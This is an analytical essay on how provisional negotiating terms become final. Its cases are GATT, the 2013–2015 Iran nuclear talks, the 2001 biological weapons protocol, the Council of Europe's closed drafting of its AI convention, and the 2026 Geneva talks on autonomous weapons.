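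The charter never came into force. More than 50 states signed it in Havana in March 1948, but Congress showed little interest, and President Truman's administration gave up on it in December 1950. The provisional agreement was already working by then. Exporters had come to rely on the lower tariffs, and any government that insisted on a permanent treaty would have had to ask its legislature to repeal old laws. New members joined on similar provisional terms. An introduction to a later edition of the agreement, which the WTO distributes, still describes every member as applying it "provisionally".

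The exception for existing laws lasted too. For decades the United States charged extra duties on subsidised imports without having to prove that the imports harmed an American industry. Part II required this proof, but the American law was older than the agreement. When governments created the WTO, its *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 1994* (1994) removed the provisional protocol and the matching clauses for later members. It kept an exemption for old laws that ban foreign-built ships from domestic routes, chiefly to protect an American law of 1920.

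Members kept changing the content of the agreement during those 47 years. They cut tariffs in successive rounds of talks and added a part on developing countries in the 1960s. But the provisional legal basis remained, along with the privileges that came with it. This did less harm than it might seem, since trade grew quickly under the agreement and the charter might well have failed anyway.

### Iran, 2013 to 2015

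The Iran talks had two provisional stages before the final text. The interim plan of November 2013 limited Iran's nuclear work for six months, renewable by mutual consent, in return for relief from some sanctions. In April 2015, negotiators in Lausanne settled the main parameters of a long-term deal. Mogherini and Zarif's *Joint Statement* (2015), published for the EU and Iran, set out these parameters briefly and with almost no numbers. The US government issued a much more detailed fact sheet. The final text, E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), followed on 14 July.

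Many of the terms concern enrichment, in which centrifuges raise the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need 3 to 5 percent and nuclear weapons about 90 percent. Reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, is a separate route to a bomb. In the table, "US" marks terms that come from the American fact sheet.

| Term | Interim plan, November 2013 | Lausanne, April 2015 | Final text, July 2015 |
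|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | No more than 5% for six months | No more than 3.67% for at least 15 years (US) | No more than 3.67% for 15 years |
| Centrifuges | No additional ones; idle ones stay idle | 6,104 installed, 5,060 of them enriching, for 10 years (US) | 5,060 at Natanz for 10 years; 1,044 at Fordow, without uranium |
| Enriched uranium | Half the 20% stock diluted, half kept as oxide | 300 kg for 15 years (US) | 300 kg for 15 years |
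| Fordow, an underground site | Enrichment up to 5% in four groups of centrifuges | No nuclear material; no enrichment for at least 15 years (US) | No enrichment or nuclear material for 15 years |
| Reprocessing | None | None; "indefinitely" (US) | None for 15 years, and no intention to start afterwards |
| EU and US sanctions | Some suspended for six months | EU "will terminate" and US "will cease" applying them; "suspended" (US) | EU terminates them; US ceases to apply them |

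Iran's interim nuclear limits mostly did not become final. Iran had kept uranium enrichment to 5 percent for a year and a half, but the final deal set a lower cap and cut the number of working centrifuges to about half of what the interim plan had allowed. The interim plan had also set out what a final deal should contain and aimed to have it in operation within a year, so both sides expected to negotiate the figures again. They missed that target and kept renewing the plan, so its first step, which took effect in January 2014, lasted two years instead of six months.

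One broader concession from 2013 did last. Since 2006 the UN Security Council had demanded that Iran suspend enrichment. The six powers accepted in the interim plan that a final settlement would include an Iranian enrichment programme. The "nothing is agreed" footnote allowed them to withdraw this concession, but from then on they argued about the programme's size. The plan may only have recorded a decision that Washington had already made, since American officials had met Iranians secretly in Oman earlier that year.

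The Lausanne figures became final almost unchanged in a little over three months. The 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz and 1,044 at Fordow in the July text add up to the 6,104 in the American fact sheet. The negotiators had good reason not to change these figures. The United States wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, and that time depends on the number of centrifuges, the size of the uranium stock and its enrichment level. If Iran had won more centrifuges in June, it would have had to accept a smaller stock.

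The wording was less stable. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *What's the Deal?* (2015) noted soon after Lausanne that the framework was concrete about some terms and general about others, and that the parties described it differently. The July text followed the joint statement's verbs on sanctions rather than the American fact sheet's "suspended". It also replaced the permanent ban on reprocessing announced in the fact sheet with a 15-year ban and a statement of intent.

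The final text was a political commitment, not a treaty. The State Department confirmed this in a letter to a member of Congress and noted that nobody had signed the document. Weybrecht (2015) quotes the letter in *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment* and concludes that a later president could legally abandon the deal. The Congressional Research Service (2017) also reported that the Obama administration considered it a political commitment. President Trump abandoned the deal in May 2018, and in July 2019 Iran exceeded the 300 kg and 3.67 percent limits.

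Under the deal, Iran also agreed to provisionally apply an additional protocol that gives international nuclear inspectors wider access, and to seek its ratification later. Iran began doing so in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021 without having ratified the protocol. Five years of practice did not make this term permanent, because Iran had accepted it in exchange for sanctions relief that it was no longer getting.

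### The biological weapons protocol, 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no system for checking compliance. In 1994 its members mandated an Ad Hoc Group, open to all of them, to negotiate a binding protocol that would strengthen the convention. The group began work in 1995 and by 2001 had a 343-page draft full of brackets. On 30 March 2001 its chair, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text of his own. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen 2001) puts its length at 210 pages.

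A chair's text had broken similar deadlocks over chemical weapons and nuclear tests, and for a while the chair's text for the biological weapons protocol also seemed to be on its way to becoming final. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that when the last session opened in July 2001, delegates speaking for over 50 of the roughly 55 states involved accepted the text as the basis for a final agreement. The United States rejected it the next day, 25 July. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said his government could not support the text "even with changes", according to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

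Mahley objected mainly that the negotiators had modelled their system of declarations and visits on the Chemical Weapons Convention. He argued that inspectors can list and visit the limited number of plants that make the ingredients of chemical weapons, but that thousands of ordinary laboratories could produce biological weapons. Visits would therefore catch few cheats, he said, while exposing companies' secrets and American biodefence work. Australia and others replied that an imperfect system would still make cheating harder.

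The remaining governments could have finished the protocol without the United States. They decided against it, according to *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (Rissanen, 2001), because the United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry and some diplomats expected China and Russia to stay out as well. After three more weeks, the group could not agree on a report of its failure. In December the United States proposed ending the whole process, and the members suspended their review conference in uproar (Brugger, *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*).

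Kenneth Ward, deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, thought the protocol would have failed anyway. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004) traces the failure to the mandate. To get consensus in 1994, Western governments let Russia add work on definitions and developing countries add work on trade and scientific cooperation. They hoped to neutralise these items later, but Russia and several developing countries treated them as promises and demanded for the next seven years that they be kept. In May 2001 China, Iran, Pakistan and others called for a return to the old bracketed draft.

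Ward had an interest in spreading the blame, and Rissanen's account of July suggests the opposition was weaker. Iran said it was ready to discuss the chair's text, and Cuba was willing to negotiate on it. But delegates already expected the American rejection, so some may have praised the text because they risked nothing by doing so. On either account, the compromise in the mandate was settled, while the treaty text was not. Nobody challenged the mandate's validity during Tóth's consultations in August.

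### When terms harden and when they dissolve

These cases differ most clearly in what each party would have had without the final text. Germany faced invasion in 1919. When the trade charter failed, governments still had the provisional agreement, which most of them liked. In 2015 Iran wanted sanctions lifted, and the United States feared having to choose between an Iranian bomb and a war. In 2001, however, the American government was content to keep the 1972 convention as it was. Provisional terms seem to become final when those who dislike them cannot block them, or would be worse off if they did.

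Putting terms into effect early helps them last, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The Paris terms became final before anyone had applied them, while Iran's 5 percent cap was replaced by a lower one after more than a year in effect. An expiry date and a list of unsettled matters probably kept that cap open to change. The signatories of the 1947 protocol set no expiry date, and its exception for old laws lasted for decades.

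A change of government can undo even settled terms. President Bush took office two months before Tóth presented his text, and President Trump abandoned the Iran deal after Obama had left office. A new government compares a text with its own alternatives and gives no weight to the concessions its predecessor made to reach it. Similarly, the other eleven governments in the Trans-Pacific Partnership suspended some of its clauses after the United States withdrew, because they no longer had a reason to accept them.

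Four cases are too few to establish any of this. Just four yes-or-no conditions (whether opponents can block the text, whether they would do worse without it, whether its terms are already in force, and whether governments change) give 16 possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them. The cases also mix different kinds of provisional term, and they are famous, while interim wording that negotiators replaced a week later leaves little trace in histories. A stronger test would take every clause that had lost its brackets by the midpoint of many negotiations and count how many reached the final text unchanged. However, negotiators in closed talks rarely publish the drafts needed for such a count.

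## The closed drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention

Four drafts of the Council of Europe's AI convention are public, so outsiders can follow some of its clauses from the first version to the last. The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and is separate from the European Union. Its convention covers how governments and companies use AI on people, and sets no limits on training frontier models.

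The early work was fairly open. Between 2019 and 2021, government delegates, companies, academics and campaign groups took part in a preparatory committee. In its feasibility study, the committee argued for a framework convention, partly because governments would accept broad principles more readily than detailed duties. In 2022 a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, took over with a mandate to negotiate. Only the 46 member states could vote. *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* lists eleven other states that took part: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay.

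### Who could join the drafting group

Schneider wrote the first text himself. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is dated 30 June and marked "restricted". The committee discussed it in Strasbourg that September, with campaign groups present. According to the Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2023), some delegations wanted a smaller drafting group, and wanted to describe the text publicly only after agreeing on its main elements. Others preferred several parallel working groups. The committee chose a single drafting group of "potential Parties" that would report to the plenary. This let in the United States, which had no vote, and kept out the campaign groups and companies that attended the plenary as observers.

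The committee's report does not name the delegations that asked for this. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a January 2023 report by the news outlet Euractiv that the United States had made the request "to avoid countries' positions becoming public". Euractiv's anonymous sources also claimed that the committee had never formally taken the decision, and that the secretariat had put it in the minutes under American pressure. The official list of decisions (Council of Europe, 2022) includes the decision, but the secretariat prepares the committee's papers, so the list cannot settle the dispute.

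Six observer organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials, wrote to Schneider to object, and asked to join the drafting group or at least to watch it. At the January 2023 plenary, four member states supported closer observation, according to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023), which does not name them. Schneider answered that the committee had already decided, and asked the voting members whether they wanted to revise the decision. They kept it, so the committee had now clearly approved the closed group, whatever had happened in September. But if Euractiv's sources were right, the secretariat had put the observers in the position of having to persuade the committee to change an existing decision, which is harder than opposing a new one.

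Schneider argued that the observers would still have a say. They had contributed to the preparatory work and commented on the zero draft. He promised a plenary before and after every drafting meeting, and said everyone would receive the new wording within a few days, with reasons for the changes, and observers could then propose their own wording.

The committee did not follow this plan closely. The drafting group met informally on 12 July and on 6 and 7 September 2023, with no plenary in between. The Council of Europe's *7th Plenary Meeting* (2023) mentions a briefing on 4 October for delegations outside the group. In a statement of 4 July, Digitale Gesellschaft's *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI* (2023), eleven organisations said they deeply regretted their exclusion from the group's "formal and informal meetings". They pointed out that the committee's own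 mandate required it to strengthen civil society participation.

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) draws on interviews with people involved in the talks. Officials told Hoxtell that a group made up only of states would work faster and speak more frankly, because national positions had been leaking. The group's papers were classified, so observers found it hard to consult their own members about them. The leaks continued, and in June 2023 the press quoted an American proposal word for word.

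### From an autumn deadline to an anniversary

In January 2023 the committee still expected to finish that year. One official told the plenary that the talks would end by September, and Schneider gave 15 November as the target. The main obstacle was the EU, which was negotiating its own AI Act. Its delegation had told the September 2022 plenary that neither the European Commission nor any EU country could take an official position on the zero draft until the EU had agreed on a mandate. This restriction applied to 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 member states. CADE's *Civil society organisations urge EU not to delay development* describes a protest by eight organisations. According to Hoxtell, Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they got their mandate in November 2022, and serious negotiation began only in spring 2023.

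The next deadline came from the Council of Europe's 75th anniversary in May 2024. Its *7th Bureau Meeting* (2023) describes plans for an anniversary event in London at which ministers could adopt the convention. In October 2023 a senior official, Claudia Luciani, told the plenary that the committee therefore had to finish at its meeting of 12 to 14 March 2024.

Missing the anniversary would have been embarrassing but would not have ended the talks, and the committee had already let one deadline pass. The American presidential election in November 2024 was probably a better reason to hurry, since a new administration might not have signed. The committee finished on time in March, and the ministers adopted the convention in Strasbourg on 17 May.

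The schedule left observers little time. The organisers scheduled the December 2023 drafting session before the plenary, so that everyone else could comment on the result, and planned the same order for March. De Capitani, in *The CoE Convention on AI*, expected observers to have less than 24 hours with the revised text. He sits on the board of trustees of the European branch of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaign group that had protested against the closed drafting. The finished text went to the ministers on 15 March as the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), restricted until they had examined it. Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*, noted that month that the announced text was not yet public. The last public draft was three months old, and governments had since settled the two most disputed clauses.

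### Three clauses in four texts

| Clause | Zero draft, June 2022 | Working draft, July 2023 | Draft of December 2023 | Adopted text, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Covered in the same way as public bodies | Direct coverage removed | Scope still open | States must address the risks but choose how |
| National security | Only military matters excluded | Wider exemption under discussion | Several alternative wordings | States need not apply the convention |
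| Remedies | Named rights, including human review | Named rights removed | Some duties reduced to "seek to ensure" | Remedies where existing obligations require them; weaker duty to notify |

The zero draft applied to AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". Statewatch described the draft as covering only the public sector, perhaps because it contained additional rules for public bodies. Schneider's revised version of January 2023 was largely similar. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which he prepared in July after the first reading, omitted the quoted phrase.

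Negotiators were then discussing two proposals for how the convention would treat private companies. Under the American "opt-in" proposal, it would apply to a country's companies only if their government chose to include them. Under the "opt-out" version that the EU preferred, it would apply to them unless their government exempted them. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) describes a stalemate over this in January 2024, when the United States and its allies threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies.

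The compromise came between January and March. Article 3 applies the whole convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, such as the bank, each state must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations or by "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen. Hoxtell calls this an opt-in, but unlike a pure opt-in, the adopted text does not let governments ignore private companies altogether. A government could still claim that very little is "appropriate".

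The zero draft excluded military matters because the organisation's statute keeps national defence out of its work. National security is much broader and can include police surveillance and intelligence work. By June 2023 governments were discussing an exemption for national security, and according to De Capitani the December draft contained several versions of it. The adopted text does not require states to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, with the understanding that they will conduct these activities "in a manner consistent with applicable international law". Hoxtell counts this as a success for civil society, although states already had to obey international law.

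The provisions on remedies changed earlier. The zero draft gave an "artificial intelligence subject", meaning a person or organisation affected by an AI decision, the right to see records of how the system was used, to know when they were dealing with a machine and to have a human review the decision. Domestic law would have determined how people could use these rights, so even this draft left governments a lot of freedom. The July draft removed the term and the specific rights.

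In the December draft, several duties had become, or might become, duties to "seek to ensure" a result, which a government can meet by trying, even if it fails. De Capitani cites a Euractiv report that negotiators had since dropped a requirement for human oversight of AI decisions affecting human rights. The adopted convention requires effective remedies only to the extent that a state's international obligations already require them, and in a way consistent with its domestic legal system. People must still be able to complain to an authority. But the right to know that one is dealing with a machine became a duty to "seek to ensure" notification "as appropriate for the context", as quoted in Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*.

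All of these drafts were provisional. The December text, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), carried a notice that every provision was still subject to scrutiny reservations, which let governments check the wording before accepting it. The named rights and the direct coverage of companies did not return after July, though the negotiators did reopen other parts. In October delegations asked them to restore an article on health and the environment, and the December draft included such a provision. According to the report De Capitani cites, it had been removed again by the end of January.

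### How far the closed group caused the changes

When the convention opened for signature, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, credited the "open and inclusive approach by which it was drafted", Irish Tech News reports. But in *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes had argued that an organisation devoted to democracy should not write rules on AI in secret, especially rules meant to make AI more transparent. They also objected that campaigners who had attended every meeting of the preparatory committee for two years, and had helped to fill in its recommendations, could not defend those recommendations while governments rewrote the text.

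The timing supports the critics. Observers and governments both commented on the zero draft, and the revised version changed little. The first draft to appear after the closed group began work dropped both the direct coverage of companies and the named rights. But the EU had also just received its mandate and governments had begun to bargain seriously, so an open committee might have made the same cuts in the spring of 2023.

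There is also direct evidence that governments wanted these changes whether or not observers were present. At the September 2022 plenary, before the drafting group existed, some delegations argued in front of the observers for concentrating on the public sector. Several delegations' written comments from that month asked for the convention to cover companies, but the British comments did not, according to Statewatch. The United States reportedly presented its opt-in proposal at a plenary in mid-2023. Its negotiators also had a domestic reason for the proposal, since Congress was still debating how to regulate AI and the Biden administration's executive order applied mostly to federal agencies.

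Several factors would have weakened the convention even if it had been drafted openly. The EU could compromise because its AI Act would bind companies in Europe whatever the convention required. Hoxtell reports that many EU countries, including France, Germany and Spain, preferred a treaty with many members to an ambitious one that few would join. The committee's mandate called for "general common principles", which also favoured a general text. According to Verfassungsblog, the overlap with the AI Act had also changed who represented governments in Strasbourg, with many delegates now drawn from the officials responsible for economic policy instead of human rights.

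Companies were also outside the drafting group, but they did well. They wanted a general treaty that created no new direct obligations for them, and their attendance at plenaries fell considerably after the July draft came out. Being outside the group therefore does not fully explain why the campaigners did badly. Companies probably did better because governments inside the group already agreed with them.

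Privacy may still have made the concessions easier. Stasavage argues that negotiators compromise more readily when their constituents cannot watch, which fits the European governments better than the American one. Everyone interested already knew that Washington wanted to leave companies out. But a European government that gave way on human review never had to explain this to the people who would have used that right. Closed drafting probably affected such details more than the main disputes, because observers saw the new wording late and could not easily tell which government to lobby. This is only an inference, since no public record shows who proposed each change.

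The missing record also makes it hard to tell who was responsible for the national security exemption. De Capitani writes that the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and others wanted security out of the convention. Hoxtell's interviewees said instead that the United States wanted national security covered, partly so that countries such as China could not join without accepting limits on it, and gave in because the EU and others could not change their position. The Commission had no mandate to include the subject. Hoxtell's version explains the EU's behaviour better, but it comes from interviews held after the talks, when participants had reputations to protect. The American position may also have changed during the talks.

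Observers did have some influence from outside. Hoxtell credits them with the duty to carry out impact assessments in Article 16 and with language in the explanatory report, a commentary published with the convention. The zero draft already provided for impact assessments, so observers may have preserved this duty more than added it. The explanatory report is also the main official guide to what the drafters meant. In the 1960s, the Council of Europe rejected a proposal to publish the preparatory records of its treaties, and it has instead issued explanatory reports, which leave out national positions.

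CAIDP welcomed the result with reservations. It blamed states outside the Council of Europe for the secretive procedure and criticised the security exemption, but recognised "the significance of the outcome".

### Who signed, and who ratified

Defenders of the closed group can reply that states outside Europe, especially the United States, would not have joined a treaty negotiated in public. A European treaty without the country with the leading AI companies would have achieved much less.

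The critics thought the organisation was copying its Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001, which Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States helped to draft. The drafting committee for that convention started in 1997, worked in private and published no draft until April 2000. Verfassungsblog links this secrecy to the mood after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which is mostly wrong because the committee had finished its work before the attacks. The United States ratified the Budapest Convention in 2006, and about 80 states have now joined. It is a good precedent for closed drafting with American participation, but governments have a stronger practical reason to join a treaty on police cooperation against crime than one that restricts their own use of AI.

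The critics' own example was Convention 108+, the modernised data protection convention that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2018. Civil society took part in the drafting, according to Verfassungsblog. Argentina, Mauritius and Uruguay have ratified it, so an open process does not deter every state outside Europe. However, all three already belonged to the older version of the convention, and the United States belonged to neither version. Openness did not make ratification quick either, since seven years later Convention 108+ still lacked the ratifications it needed to enter into force.

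For the AI convention, signatures support the reply better than ratifications do. Of the eleven participants that are not members of the Council of Europe, five have signed and none has ratified. The United States and Israel signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, followed by Canada and Japan in February 2025 and Uruguay in September 2025. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not signed.

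Even the signatures do not show that the drafting had to be closed. The threat Akin Gump describes, that the United States and its allies would not sign a treaty that bound private companies, was about the text. They might have signed the same weak text if campaigners had watched them negotiate it. The reported American request to keep national positions private is evidence that the United States valued secrecy, but not that it would have quit if the talks had been open.

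It is also early to judge the AI convention by its ratifications, since the United States took almost five years to ratify the Budapest Convention. But the AI convention has one ratification 27 months after opening for signature, while the Budapest Convention had four at the same point. American ratification looks unlikely soon, because President Trump has rescinded the Biden executive order that the American negotiators had relied on.

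Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, offers two explanations for the delay. Ratification may require a vote in parliament, legal checks and new domestic laws. And once the convention is in force, its members will begin meeting to interpret it and monitor compliance, which could make vague duties more demanding. Governments that have signed but not ratified already get credit for supporting the first binding AI treaty, without yet having to carry out its detailed obligations.

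As of late October 2026, the 21 signatories were 15 member states of the Council of Europe, the five non-members and the EU. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey were the only member states outside the EU that had not signed. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, during a ministerial meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). Overheid.nl lists declarations from three signatories on how they will deal with private companies. The EU and Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies, the EU through the AI Act, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

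The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. Because the EU signed on behalf of its 27 countries, those three will probably have to come from Council members outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. As of 4 December 2026, no second ratification is publicly known. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, so even if four more signatories ratified before the end of December, it would not enter into force before April 2027.

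## The final nights of the 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, governments stated their positions in open meetings and votes but settled the final wording in private, on one night in September 2026 and another in November. By contrast, the public drafts of the AI convention show how its wording changed but rarely who wanted the changes.

In September a group of government experts adopted a report listing elements of a possible "instrument", a word that can mean anything from a treaty to voluntary guidelines. In November a review conference adopted a mandate for the group's next two years of work. Neither text is a treaty or obliges a state to change how it builds or uses weapons. Governments fought over them because any later treaty would probably start from them. It is too early to know whether the September elements will become binding by 2028.

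Both bodies belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework convention with 128 parties. Its detailed rules are in five protocols, each on a kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers, and the newest protocol dates from 2003. The parties decide by consensus.

### Three years of drafting

Under their 2023 mandate, the experts were to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls this a carefully crafted formula. The wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text without either side conceding whether it should become one. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text", a single negotiating draft that he revised after each round.

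The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. It prohibits using such a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It opens with a notice that there is no consensus on any part until there is consensus on the whole text.

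In July 2026 the chair put a revised version into a draft report. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, called it a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. But its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also objected that the draft no longer limited these weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry civilians in the afternoon, and a weapon that still lists it as a target could kill them.

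The July draft also required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Those four words became the best-known cuts of the September session, but they were also missing from the previous December's text. The chair must have added or restored them in 2026, so they were less settled than three years of drafting might suggest.

The last session ran from 31 August to 4 September. The parties had set these dates at a 31-minute meeting in November 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. In den Bosch opened the session by saying the group's time had "effectively run its course" (United Nations, 2026).

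On Thursday 3 September he presented another revision in open session. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, not an official record, gives his reasons for the main changes. He had deleted a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law, because some delegations rejected its "shall" as treaty language and changing it to "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion.

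Most speakers were otherwise ready to accept the text. South Korea said the group had reached its destination, and Switzerland called the draft a minimum that further deletions would endanger. Russia welcomed a step in the right direction but wanted more "fine-tuning". The American delegate called the remaining work a technical exercise in stating the law accurately. The chair sent the paragraphs on human control to an informal meeting that evening.

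### Friday 4 September

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post investigation based on documents and accounts from three people familiar with the closed talks. It reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. The UN switched off its cameras, and officials asked civil society observers to leave. The United States and Russia each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations.

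The group had held 30 days of formal meetings over three years. If each day had the usual six hours, the meetings totaled 180 hours, and the last day's revision took about a twelfth as long.

The chair briefly returned to a formal meeting on Friday evening to record how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the test was what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or main function. Under those proposals, a manufacturer could have argued that a weapon with an autonomous mode was mainly meant for remote control.

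The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group picked out by the people planning the attack, such as a particular column of tanks. If an officer only tells a weapon to look for tanks, and the weapon selects which ones to hit, the phrase does not exclude that weapon from the description. His explanation gives later interpreters a record that closed groups often fail to leave.

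At the same meeting, Turkey's delegate said that clauses containing "must" only reflected obligations each state already had, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The chair then proposed to "stop the clock" and asked the parties to reconvene in Room 3 at 7.30 p.m. This explains why he later dated the adoption to Friday 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September.

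According to the UN website, the recording of this meeting was shortened from three hours and 14 minutes to nine minutes. The surviving transcript has only about 1,100 words, or roughly nine minutes of speech, so the editor probably removed a long wait and no debate.

The recording does help date the revisions. Even if the meeting in Room 3 ran until 6 a.m., it would account for only ten and a half of the 15 hours. The rest must have come before the meeting, and no public record covers that time.

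### What the report lost and kept

| Provision | December 2025 draft | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction to military objects | Included | Gone by the July draft |
| No making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | Included | Chair deleted it on 3 September |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent | In the July draft; gone from the final report |
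| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" for them | Gone from the final report |
| Human review of what a weapon selects | Human assessment of legal obligations, including in target selection | Review of AI-selected targets deleted on the last day |
| References to design and development | Included | Gone from the final report |
| Human judgement and control | Included | Kept in revised form |
| Human responsibility for decisions | Included | Kept |

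According to Human Rights Watch, the report also narrowed the applicable rules from international law in general to international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. This change leaves out human rights law, which is much stricter about when police may use force. The ICRC had warned in August that police might acquire autonomous weapons built to attack people.

Several gaps in the report are known only from what governments said afterwards. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, France listed subjects the report did not cover, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission. The December draft had covered both. Turkey was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters on Friday evening, so the limits on changing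 them may have been removed in Room 3.

The report still contains an agreed description of autonomous weapons, which the group had failed for years to produce. It affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. It also contains measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. The chair told the preparatory meeting that these are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects. That requirement keeps part of the idea behind "predictable" and "explainable", but gives engineers less to test.

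By refusing to join consensus, two delegations could force the others to choose between a shorter report and no report, although they could not delete text on their own. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had demanded last-minute deletions and changes, some of them fundamental, but it still joined the consensus.

### Is existing law enough?

The United States and Russia based their position on existing humanitarian law, which already requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions, whatever the weapon. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that Washington therefore preferred something closer to guidelines than a treaty. According to a senior diplomat quoted in the article, the American position had hardened over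 the previous six months. The United States had formally asked at least six countries for support on the draft.

Some of the deletions may have a less cynical explanation. A government that thinks a text should only restate existing law has a reason to remove terms that are not established in law. The chair had acknowledged on Thursday that some delegations did not regard the terms in the paragraph on predictability as agreed legal terms with a shared meaning. This explanation is less convincing for the deleted review of targets, which states could have kept as a recommended practice without calling it law.

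Russia's representative at the November conference, Konstantin Vorontsov, said that existing law fully applied to these weapons and did not need modernising. Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* also quotes Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at a Russian Foreign Ministry academy, who said Moscow opposed premature bans but not rules as such. He said it feared that a treaty aimed at "killer robots" would also cover highly automated weapons already in service, and argued that governments should agree on what they were regulating before setting a date for signing.

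Russia had joined the consensus on the September description of autonomous weapons, which weakens this objection, though Russia could reply that the description was explicitly open to change. Campaigners attribute Russia's opposition to its alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine.

Most governments in the talks wanted new rules. Austria warned that without them each country would interpret the law in its own way. The ICRC goes further, saying existing law leaves a gap. It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to attack people, because it finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a machine could reliably spare a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. It would restrict all other autonomous weapons.

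The convention's own history supports one part of the majority's case, that a specific ban can be useful even when general rules already apply. Governments adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995 although the laws of war already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. But a precise ban on autonomous weapons is harder to write, because many weapons have some autonomous functions, while a blinding laser is easy to recognise.

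### Open opposition in October

By September, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate, according to Human Rights Watch. Of these, 70 were among the convention's 128 parties, or 55 percent. Stop Killer Robots (2026), which keeps the count, had listed 66 such parties before the session, so the weaker text had not put supporters off.

Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed in October to negotiate for 25 days and finish a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee in November, proposed a slower plan in which the experts would negotiate for 15 days in each of the next two years and complete a draft protocol by 2028. He and the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, began closed consultations on 28 October, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks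 to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

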